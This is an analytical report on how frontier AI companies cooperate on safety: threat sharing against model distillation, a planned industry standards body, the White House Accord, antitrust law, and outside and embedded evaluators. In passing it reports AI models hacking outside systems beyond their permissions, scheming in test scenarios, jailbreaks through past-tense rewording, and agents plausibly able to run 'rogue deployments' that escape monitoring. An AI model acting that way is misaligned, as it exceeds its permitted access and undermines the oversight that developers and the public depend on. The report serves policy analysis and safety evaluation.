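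If a developer catches someone testing a new jailbreak on its model and blocks the account before any harm occurs, it can warn other developers immediately and does not need to tell a regulator. If the jailbreak contributes to a serious attack, the developer may also have to notify an authority, and its own engineers have to stop the attack. The Forum argues that a warning between companies should not by itself trigger a duty to report, because companies would then share less. It recommends voluntary channels for near misses and narrow, precise definitions of what must be reported.

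That is a sound point about incentives, but it comes from a body whose members would have to file the reports. If six companies know about a near miss and no government does, all six can improve their safeguards while nobody outside the industry learns that the risk is growing. The Forum says it is exploring exchange with governments, and Meserole pointed out that many developers already have voluntary channels to the US government, but those channels also depend on companies' willingness to share what they know.

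### The distillation case

The Forum's best-known use concerns the copying of models through distillation. In distillation, a developer sends many prompts to a strong "teacher" model and trains a cheaper "student" model on the answers. Companies often do this with their own models. Distillation is adversarial when outsiders do it covertly, usually in breach of the teacher's terms of use. Each method they use also has innocent uses, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). A company that sees only its own traffic may therefore struggle to tell a copier from a heavy user. Exchanging information with rivals could help it spot the same pattern at several companies.

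On 6 April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to help detect attempts to copy their models. The Star's reprint, *US tech giants unite to combat model copying in China* (2026), reports that OpenAI confirmed its part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), from the think tank FDD, describes an announcement by all three companies, which is more than Bloomberg's account supports.

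The safety argument against copying is that it transfers a model's abilities without its safeguards. A student trained on answers about chemistry or hacking may learn the skill but little of the teacher's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Meserole testified that foreign rivals could use copying to build up their AI faster and use it against the United States, and that if they release the student openly, criminals anywhere can run it without a company watching. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the AI policy institute IAPS, also points to Chinese companies copying models that could have military uses. It describes the industry's own defences as necessary but insufficient and recommends that the government step in.

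The commercial argument against unauthorised distillation does not depend on a catastrophe. Imitations can undercut the originals on price and take their customers, and one person familiar with US officials' estimates told Bloomberg that the practice costs American laboratories billions of dollars in profit every year. Tech Brew observed that it was hitting the companies' businesses hard, and contrasted it with Apple's reported payment of about $1 billion a year to Google to use Gemini in improving Siri. Helen Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate that the industry largely sees distillation by researchers as legitimate as long as they aren't trying to build commercial competitors. A safety standard would instead depend on whether the distilled model had adequate safeguards, regardless of who trained it. Chinese state media, quoted in Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese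 'distillation'* (2026), saw the report as evidence of American "anxiety over China's rapid progress".

Both motives are probably real, and the Forum's rules give companies a reason to stress the first. The 2025 agreement permits the use of shared information only for safety and security, so if the three companies relied on it, they had to treat copying as a security threat and not just as lost revenue. But the commercial motive would have been enough to bring them together, because each gains when the others help catch a copier, and none gives up an advantage over the other two. The case shows that fierce rivals can work together quickly against a common adversary, but it's weak evidence that they'd share a finding that would lose them sales or a lead.

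If the exchange keeps a dangerous capability out of a model with no safeguards, the public is safer even if the companies acted for money. Its effect on the race is harder to judge. Slower copying would lengthen the American lead, which in Armstrong and colleagues' model leaves more room for precautions. But Stafford and colleagues found that a frustrated laggard may gamble on technology it barely understands. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would also remain as close to each other in the race as before.

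Sharing threat information did not end the copying. Five months later, Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that American companies were still warning about it and that China was threatening countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models. Direct attacks might be easy to stop, but a copier can also buy records of other people's conversations with a model, which a company watching its own accounts may not notice.

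### The AI Safety Fund

The Forum also distributes money for research. The four founding companies set up the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page gives the fund's size as more than $10 million, and the annual report gives it as $12 million.

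The AI Safety Fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and just over $5.2 million to 11 in its second. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* says that reviewers chose the second group from more than 100 proposals. Apollo Research received money to build monitors that look for scheming (covert pursuit of a goal) using only an AI agent's outward behaviour. Morgan State University is comparing how people perform in cybersecurity with and without AI tools. Most of the other projects in that round also measure dangers or test defences. An earlier grant supported the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions that test whether a model can help someone solve practical problems in a virus laboratory. Regulators and academics can use the test as well as companies, so this part of the Forum's work extends beyond its members.

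The fund is tiny compared with what its backers spend. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026) reported that OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which implies costs of about $20.9 billion in three months. At that rate OpenAI alone spends $12 million in about 76 minutes. The companies also pay for their own safety research, so the fund shows how much they have contributed to this shared effort, not how much they care about safety.

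The fund's management has also moved closer to the developers. The Meridian Institute, a separate organisation, ran the fund until it announced its own closure in June 2025. The Forum, which the developers finance and oversee, then took over and now manages grants for independent tests of their models. This doesn't necessarily corrupt the choice of projects, and FAR.AI, one of the grantees, later published test results that embarrassed a founding member. But researchers who hope for another grant have a reason to soften their criticism of the developers.

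### How far it substitutes for a merger

Exchanging warnings improves security the most. In Scher's hypothetical example, a thief has a 33 percent chance of robbing each of three developers, and so a 70 percent chance of robbing at least one, compared with 50 percent for a merged project. Suppose the thief tries the three in turn, and if the first attempt fails, that developer notices and warns the others, which cuts the thief's chance against each of them to 10 percent. The chance of at least one theft is then 1 − 0.67 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 46 percent, slightly lower than for the merged project. If the last developer is outside the exchange, the chance rises to 60 percent. The exchange also doesn't help if the first attempt succeeds, because the warning comes too late, or if it fails without anyone noticing.

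The exchange also spreads some safety findings, mostly about what can go wrong. It can turn one company's private worry into common knowledge, so that every company knows of the danger and knows that the others know too. A developer that strengthens its safeguards against biological weapons is less afraid of losing customers if its rivals have seen the same evidence and are likely to respond. In May 2025 the Forum described an emerging consensus among its members on when a model's biological abilities call for further assessment or stronger safeguards.

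Four of the five American companies that train leading models belong to the Forum, but xAI does not, which limits this benefit. In the earlier example of five independent developers, the share captured would fall from 48 to 38 percent if only xAI missed the safety gain. Warnings about attacks are also unlikely to bring as large a cut as the example assumes, since they do little about a model that is misaligned in a way nobody has noticed.

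Developers save some effort when they use a common test, and the fund pays for a few extra researchers, but neither adds nearly as many people or as much compute to safety work as a merged project could. The number of places where a dangerous system could arise also stays the same.

The agreement also leaves race pressure in place, because the first company to release a better model still wins the customers and no member shares in another's profits. Cheaper safeguards might let companies be a little more cautious without slowing down, but risk compensation could offset some of that gain.

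To slow down together, the members would need to know what their rivals are building and act on it. Reports of capabilities of concern could help them find out sooner, shortening the detection delay that undermines restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But reporting is voluntary, so a company that wanted to build a secret lead could send no reports. Even when all six companies have seen a warning, each still decides for itself what to release. Common rules would have to come from somewhere else, perhaps from the safety standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

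## The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI and the limits set by antitrust law

The Standards Authority for Frontier AI is a private regulator that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to set up for their own industry. Unlike the Frontier Model Forum, it would write common rules for releasing models. Its name is tentative, and the three companies hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

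The idea goes back to July 2026, when Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an American organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before release. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), he expected the industry to pay most of the cost, because large-scale testing needs world-class experts and a lot of compute. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies were in talks before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly urged AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed the work three days later.

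At first the companies wanted the federal government to oversee the Authority. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, so the companies went ahead on their own. The Authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. Its founders have considered several well-known people for chief executive. They have not specified what the Authority could do to a company that broke its rules.

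### The FINRA model

The founders based their plan on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit body that regulates American stockbrokers. Federal law requires nearly every broker that deals with the public to belong to it. More than 3,000 firms do, and their fees fund most of its work. FINRA's examiners inspect each firm on a regular cycle and can demand records at other times. If they find a breach, FINRA can fine, suspend or expel the firm, and expulsion normally puts a broker out of business.

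The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises FINRA. It approves most of FINRA's rules, inspects its work, and hears appeals from firms and individuals that FINRA has punished. In 2024, a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision.

| Feature | FINRA | Standards Authority, as planned |
| --- | --- | --- |
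| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all brokers | Voluntary, with three founders |
| Rules | FINRA writes them and the SEC approves most of them | The Authority writes them without government approval |
| Examinations | FINRA's own staff, with a right to see records | Outside auditors whom the Authority certifies |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion from the industry | Not yet set out |
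| Government supervision | The SEC | None |

Most importantly, the Authority would lack compulsory membership. FINRA can expel any single member without much harm to itself. But if the Authority expelled Google, it would lose one of its three founders, and Google could keep releasing Gemini models.

FINRA has strong powers, but it and its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without uncovering his fraud, which he ran through an advisory business outside their jurisdiction. A standard for testing models before release could leave a similar gap, because a developer can use a dangerous model internally for months without releasing it.

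### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The White House asked the companies for promises while they were planning their own regulator. On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). All five leading American developers signed, including xAI, which isn't in the Frontier Model Forum. Nvidia, which also signed, supplies much of the industry's computing hardware.

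Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks:

1. The developer monitors what its model can do and whether it is aligned, both in training and in use. This includes cyber, biological and chemical risks, and making sure that the model does not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
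3. An independent outside auditor assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies had given the public reasons to want such checks. Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had reported models reaching beyond their test environments. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Under the fourth layer, such a warning should reach board members whom those executives don't control.

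The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House published the first ones after its AI task force met with the companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and its board committee should aim to have met. Nobody has set a date for the auditors to finish. The companies will probably hire their first auditors before the Standards Authority is ready to certify any, so each company will have to decide who counts as competent and independent.

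No law enforces the Accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball takes the Accord as a sign that the United States will stick to self-regulation, although the text allows that laws might follow. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start".

The administration can still put pressure on companies. Its task force told them in October to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But this pressure depends on what the president wants, and two weeks before the signing he dismissed fears of AI catastrophe as a hoax.

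### What antitrust law allows

The signatories of the Accord also agreed to meet regularly to establish safety standards. Competitors who agree on how they will do business have to consider antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price fixing, without considering whether they had benefits. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A company that loses a private antitrust lawsuit normally pays three times the damage it caused.

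Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, points out that the possibility of an antitrust case may discourage companies from cooperating, even if they would win it. How justified that fear is depends on what they want to do together.

Exchanging safety findings carries the least antitrust risk. If Anthropic tells Google that a certain training method teaches models to deceive their testers, for example, Google can build a safer product without learning anything about Anthropic's prices. The risk grows if the message also reveals when Anthropic's next model will come out, because Google could then delay its own. Companies can reduce this risk by sending findings through a third party that removes the commercial details.

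Agreeing on a standard is riskier, because established companies can write it to keep others out. Courts generally apply the rule of reason to standards, since buyers benefit from knowing that a product meets one, but they punish abuse. In the 1970s, an executive at a maker of boiler safety devices also sat on a committee that interpreted the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' boiler code. He helped arrange an official letter suggesting that a new competitor's device was unsafe, and his company's sales staff used it to win over customers. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the society itself liable. The Standards Authority would face the same danger if employees of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic decided whether a competitor's model was safe.

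An agreement to delay releases carries the most antitrust risk, because it keeps a product from customers, as cartels do to raise prices. Felstead puts restrictions on output first among the antitrust concerns he examines. The companies would presumably defend a delay by arguing that competition was making AI unsafe. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a very similar defence from a society of engineers, which had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that it would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that competitors cannot justify such a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

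A safety test can delay a dangerous model without setting a release date. Three companies that agree not to release a model before March have restricted output. If they instead agree that every model must first pass a published test for help with biological weapons, a company that passes in January can release in January. The companies still compete, and the test holds back only models that fail. This is one reason to expect the Authority to use tests. The Sherman Act's ban on restraints of trade applies to agreements, so a company may also slow down on its own, as Sam Altman told the UN Security Council in September that OpenAI would do.

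The coordinated pause that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023 is a harder case. Under their proposal, when one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, the other developers hear about it and also pause related work until adequate safeguards are in place. The pause depends on evidence of danger, which makes it easier to defend under the rule of reason. But it also stops related work at companies whose own models have not failed any test, so a court might see it as a restriction on output.

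Trump's approval of the Accord wouldn't protect the companies from a lawsuit. In a 1940 case, oil companies accused of fixing prices argued that government officials had known about their scheme and gone along with it, but the Supreme Court ruled that the officials' tacit approval gave the companies no immunity. FINRA is in a stronger position because Congress gave the SEC the power to supervise it, so courts often treat its regulatory decisions as exempt from antitrust law.

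That protection has limits. The New York Stock Exchange, another private regulator under the SEC, had its members cut their direct telephone wires to a Dallas broker without giving him a hearing. The SEC had no power to review that decision, so in 1963 the Supreme Court let the broker sue under antitrust law. When the Standards Authority's founders gave up on federal oversight, they also lost the most obvious route to this kind of protection. The Authority would need that protection more if it punished companies more effectively.

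### Guidance, safe harbours and exemptions

Official guidance would be the quickest remedy. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had joint guidelines on how they judged cooperation between competitors from 2000 until they withdrew them in December 2024. The guidelines accepted that such cooperation could benefit consumers. Earlier in 2024, Anthropic had asked regulators to explain what AI companies could do together on safety, and in June 2026 Meserole was still asking Congress for clarity. A company can also ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a particular plan. However, neither guidance nor a favourable answer stops a state or a private competitor from suing.

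A safe harbour is a law that reduces the legal risk for companies that meet certain conditions. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act provides one for joint research. If partners notify the government of a research venture, courts judge it under the rule of reason, and partners who lose a lawsuit pay the actual damages instead of three times that amount. In 2004 Congress extended the Act to bodies that develop voluntary standards, provided that they are open to interested parties and have fair procedures. The Authority might qualify if it gave smaller developers and outside experts a real say, but the extension protects only the standards body, not the companies that take part in it. Felstead suggests building on existing laws of this sort to protect safety cooperation between AI companies.

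The strongest remedy is an exemption written into law. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed a narrow one that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, cites a person familiar with the matter as saying that the proposal had become part of the annual defence bill. In mid-September, Congress looked unlikely to pass any of the AI proposals before it by the end of the year. As the article describes it, the exemption would make it legally safer for companies to exchange warnings, but it wouldn't cover an agreement to delay releases.

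OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that the three companies did not need an antitrust waiver to coordinate on safety. He is probably right about exchanging findings and developing a voluntary test, but his claim would be harder to justify if the Authority began to fine companies or shut them out of the market.

### The dispute over self-regulation

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to the largest companies setting them. A $20 million testing programme, for example, would hardly affect Google but could ruin a smaller developer. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, and the former Meta executive Nick Clegg also criticised the idea.

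Critics can cite the car industry as a precedent. American carmakers pooled their research on pollution controls in the 1950s and 1960s. In 1969 the Justice Department sued them, alleging that they had used this cooperation to avoid competing with each other and had delayed installing cleaner equipment. They settled without admitting the allegations. Cooperation on safety can slow progress on safety if every member benefits from doing less. An AI developer that would otherwise advertise stronger safeguards might adopt only the common minimum.

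Lehane replied that companies do better to work together on safety, as many industries have done, and gave airlines as an example. American airlines do share safety data with one another, but through programmes that involve the Federal Aviation Administration, which licenses them and can ground their aircraft. The example therefore supports cooperation between competitors more than cooperation without a regulator.

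OpenAI also says it would support legislation. Lehane named two bipartisan efforts in Congress and described the company's attitude as "whatever we can get through". The three companies asked for federal oversight of their standards body before they planned one without it, so it would be unfair to say that they chose self-regulation over a law that was ready to pass. But Gomez's objection still holds, because the founders could admit smaller developers and independent experts to the Authority's governing board without waiting for Congress.

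### What would make a standard bind

A standard that every developer had to obey could greatly reduce race pressure. The 2013 race model by Armstrong and colleagues doesn't include a minimum standard, but one is easy to add. Suppose five teams know each other's skill, m and enmity are both 1, and no team may choose a safety level below 0.5. The runner-up can no longer drop all its precautions, so the leader can set its safety at 0.5 plus the size of its lead without falling behind. The risk of disaster falls from 83 to 34 percent. Merging the five teams into two instead would reduce it only to 67 percent.

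Suppose that one of the five, no more skilled than the others on average, stays outside the standard. Because it can cut corners that the others cannot, its chance of winning rises from 20 to 69 percent, and the overall risk is 55 percent. A single outsider therefore removes more than two-fifths of the benefit, and each member can see how much it would gain by leaving. The model exaggerates the temptation to leave, but the problem would remain if cutting corners brought a smaller advantage.

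Fines would have to be very large to remove the incentive to break the rules. Suppose a company earns an extra $500 million by releasing a model before testing is complete, and auditors catch half of such breaches. The fine must exceed $1 billion to make the breach unprofitable on average. In 2021 FINRA ordered the broker Robinhood to pay about $70 million, its largest penalty up to then. At its recent rate of revenue, OpenAI takes in that much in about 15 hours. FINRA's threat to remove a firm from the industry matters far more than its fines, but the Authority could make that threat only if somebody gave it control over access to the market.

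Congress could require developers of frontier models to join, as it did with brokers. Short of that, the government could buy only certified models, which would matter to companies that want defence contracts. Insurers and large customers could also insist on a certificate. Nvidia could in theory refuse to sell chips to developers that reject the standard, but if it did so by agreement with their competitors, it would invite the kind of lawsuit that the Dallas broker brought.

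If a company publicly promises to follow the standard and secretly breaks it, the Federal Trade Commission could treat the promise as deceptive under existing law. This modest sanction would deter a company from lying about compliance, but not from leaving the Authority openly.

Two of the five leading American developers, Meta and xAI, are not founders of the Authority, and neither is any Chinese developer. But Meta and xAI have signed the Accord, so the same four layers of checks could become the basis of a standard for all five American developers. American customers and government buyers could put some pressure on Chinese developers, but they have little influence over models that people download and run themselves. If Chinese models approach the frontier while the Authority's members wait for test results, the members will find it harder to defend the delay to their investors.

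The Authority's other benefits would be smaller. It would spread safety findings by building them into its tests, although a test can show a developer that its model deceives people but not how to train one that doesn't. If the companies funded testing on the scale Hassabis had in mind, they would add experts and compute to safety work. The functions reported so far don't include protecting model weights from theft, and the Authority wouldn't reduce the number of places where a dangerous system could arise.

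If all members used the same test, they would also all miss the same problems. If the test missed a certain kind of deceptive model, every member could release one with a certificate that made customers less careful. The Authority could reduce this danger by requiring several auditors to design their own tests and letting them examine more than the finished product. Members would then have to give those auditors access to the models they use internally, which show a developer's lead over its competitors most clearly and which developers are under the most pressure to keep from outsiders.

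## Companies opening their models to rivals and outside evaluators

Developers began giving outsiders some access to their models before anyone planned a standards authority. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models. By the end of 2026, both had agreed to let outside researchers work in their offices and study unreleased models.

### The 2025 cross-evaluation

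OpenAI and Anthropic each tested the other's models with the safety tests they used on their own. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI's staff used Claude through a public interface, and both companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside the models because these would have interfered with the tests (OpenAI, 2025, *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise*). The exercise covered only released models, so neither company had to reveal its progress on its next one.

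OpenAI tested four kinds of behaviour. One was whether models follow the right instructions when instructions conflict. OpenAI gave each model a secret password and tried to trick the model into revealing it. Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored perfectly. The Claude models also did slightly better than o3 when users pushed them to break the operator's rules, but they had an advantage because OpenAI's testers had found the prompts for this test by attacking OpenAI's own models.

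To test resistance to jailbreaks, OpenAI used 60 forbidden questions, each disguised in about 20 ways. The two Claude models did somewhat worse than o3 and o4-mini, mainly when questions were reworded in the past tense. When asked which tactics for promoting racism had been most effective in the past, both Claude models supplied a list, while o3 and o4-mini resisted. However, after reading the failures, OpenAI's staff concluded that most of the measured gap came from the automatic grader, which had marked some tactful refusals as failures. The grader made such mistakes with every model, but more often with the Claude models.

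Claude declined to answer as many as 70 percent of the factual questions, and its accuracy was still low when it answered. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined less often but made up more answers.

The last group of tests measured scheming in 13 scenarios from the evaluation company Apollo Research, in which an AI agent has conflicting goals. Average scheming rates were below 25 percent, according to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Sonnet 4 schemed least. Opus 4 did worse when it could reason before acting than when it couldn't.

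Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for behaviors including flattery of users, whistleblowing, self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. Anthropic found no model seriously misaligned. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that o3 behaved best, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

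### What the companies learned from each other

OpenAI's list of lessons includes no dangerous flaw that its own staff had missed. OpenAI was already working on most of the problems Anthropic found. Some of the scenarios were new to it, such as those on whistleblowing and bizarre behaviour, which lay outside its priority areas. It also had reason to re-examine its own tests, because a grader that scores one company's style of refusal correctly can score another's wrongly. Anthropic received clear evidence that rewording a request as history could get past Claude's training, though it may have known this already.

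It's hard to credit the exercise with changing a model. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August 2025, a few weeks before it and Anthropic published their results, and reported that the model was less prone to flattery and misuse than its predecessors. But OpenAI attributed part of the improvement to one of its own training techniques and none to Anthropic's findings.

The two companies don't appear to have published a second round of tests. OpenAI had found the tests straightforward to run, so difficulty probably isn't the reason. But relations were strained. That same August, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for allegedly breaking its terms of service, although it said access for safety testing would continue.

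Anthropic, quoted in VentureBeat, argued for comparing findings because there are too many possible scenarios for any one team to explore. A second team adds less if it overlooks the same things as the first. Suppose a company's own tests miss 20 percent of serious flaws, and so do its rival's. If their misses are independent, only 4 percent of flaws escape both. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, that figure rises to 12 percent under the formula Choi and colleagues use for shared flaws.

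In the earlier example, five developers each had a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If all of that risk came from flaws that tests miss, and developers fixed everything the tests found, a second tester with a correlation of 0.5 would cut each developer's risk to 3 percent, which is 48 percent of the benefit of merging. A fully independent tester would cut it to 1 percent, about as good as merging. These assumptions are generous, especially the one about fixing everything, but the example shows why a tester who thinks differently is more useful than one who repeats the company's own tests.

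### METR's Frontier Risk Report

A rival has the expertise to test a developer's unreleased frontier model, but also has the most to gain from learning how it works. Developers have therefore shown these models to outside evaluators instead. The most prominent is METR, a non-profit that has assessed models from OpenAI and Anthropic since 2023. In a November 2025 progress report, METR (2025) announced that it would start to assess whole companies as well as single models, and combine the results into an assessment of the risk from the industry.

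Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot, which covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. xAI was the only one of the five leading American developers that did not take part. The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and shared non-public information, such as how they used those models in their own work. METR published the results in May.

METR concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that the companies' internal AI agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents that run on their own without people knowing. METR did not conclude that any agents had done this, but the finding means that control can start to fail before a model is released to customers.

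METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) includes a statement that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. This makes the pilot an encouraging precedent. Four rivals let the same outsider examine their best models in the same month, and each could then read that it was not the only company facing the danger.

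### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators used to see a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late because some of the worst risks arise while a company uses the model internally, and much depends on how well the company monitors it. Apollo cites the incident in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. The problem arose much earlier in development, so a test of the finished model could not have caught it.

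On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Anthropic moved first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and desks. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, adds that they can use almost the same tools and systems as Anthropic's risk assessment team. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, but gives them less access and less freedom to publish.

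OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations and a narrower task for each, which it set out in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms differ considerably:

| Evaluator | What it examines | What it may see | Limits on publishing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from the company's models and practices | Nearly everything that the company's own risk team can see | Anthropic can require redactions but can't veto a report |
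| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine human control in training, testing or internal use | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, for four months | OpenAI can request redactions, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Saved versions of the model and records from that run | OpenAI can redact confidential material and ask for a delay |
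| Transluce at OpenAI | How good the company's own alignment tests are | A handful of models, including at least one internal one, and their written reasoning, for six weeks | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can publish nothing about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Model internals | Goodfire reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers and will publish some of what it learns |

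OpenAI's terms fall well short of Altman's promise. Transluce warns in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

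The rule on conversations matters because employees often know which questions to ask. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

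According to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026), OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Delaying publication is normal practice with software flaws and protects the public if the delay is short, but a long delay could let a company release a model before customers learn what the assessors found.

### Redactions and the power to end the arrangement

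METR's access to Anthropic is the deepest. Its first major report from there, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own AI research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know where the gaps are, but they still have to trust METR's judgement much more than with the Frontier Risk Report.

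The value of METR's evaluations depends heavily on its independence. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. However, METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains that METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models. Transluce isn't taking payment for its pilot either.

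Gyges's other objection is harder to answer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors, while Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes. Apollo's and Transluce's pilots at OpenAI expire after a few months or weeks, and OpenAI decides whether to grant any further access that Transluce requests. The White House Accord calls for outside auditors, but no law enforces it.

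The evaluators have some leverage. Transluce will report publicly what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can also take a dispute to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive Transluce's findings without redactions. A company that expelled its evaluators would face awkward questions from the press and perhaps from Congress. But this leverage is weakest when the company has the most to hide, because the evaluators' report may then harm it more than the bad publicity from expelling them would.

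### One evaluator at several companies

According to its website, METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Few outsiders have seen as much of how several of these companies handle the same problem. METR reports that its staff spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing the systems that watch the company's own AI agents. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes three weeks of the same kind of testing inside OpenAI, by METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research.

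An evaluator who works with several companies can carry methods from one to the next. Someone who has learned how to test one monitoring system will test another faster and know what a good one looks like. If every company faces the same test, none can easily claim that its weaker safeguards are normal for the industry. The certified auditors that the Standards Authority proposes could spread good practice in the same way.

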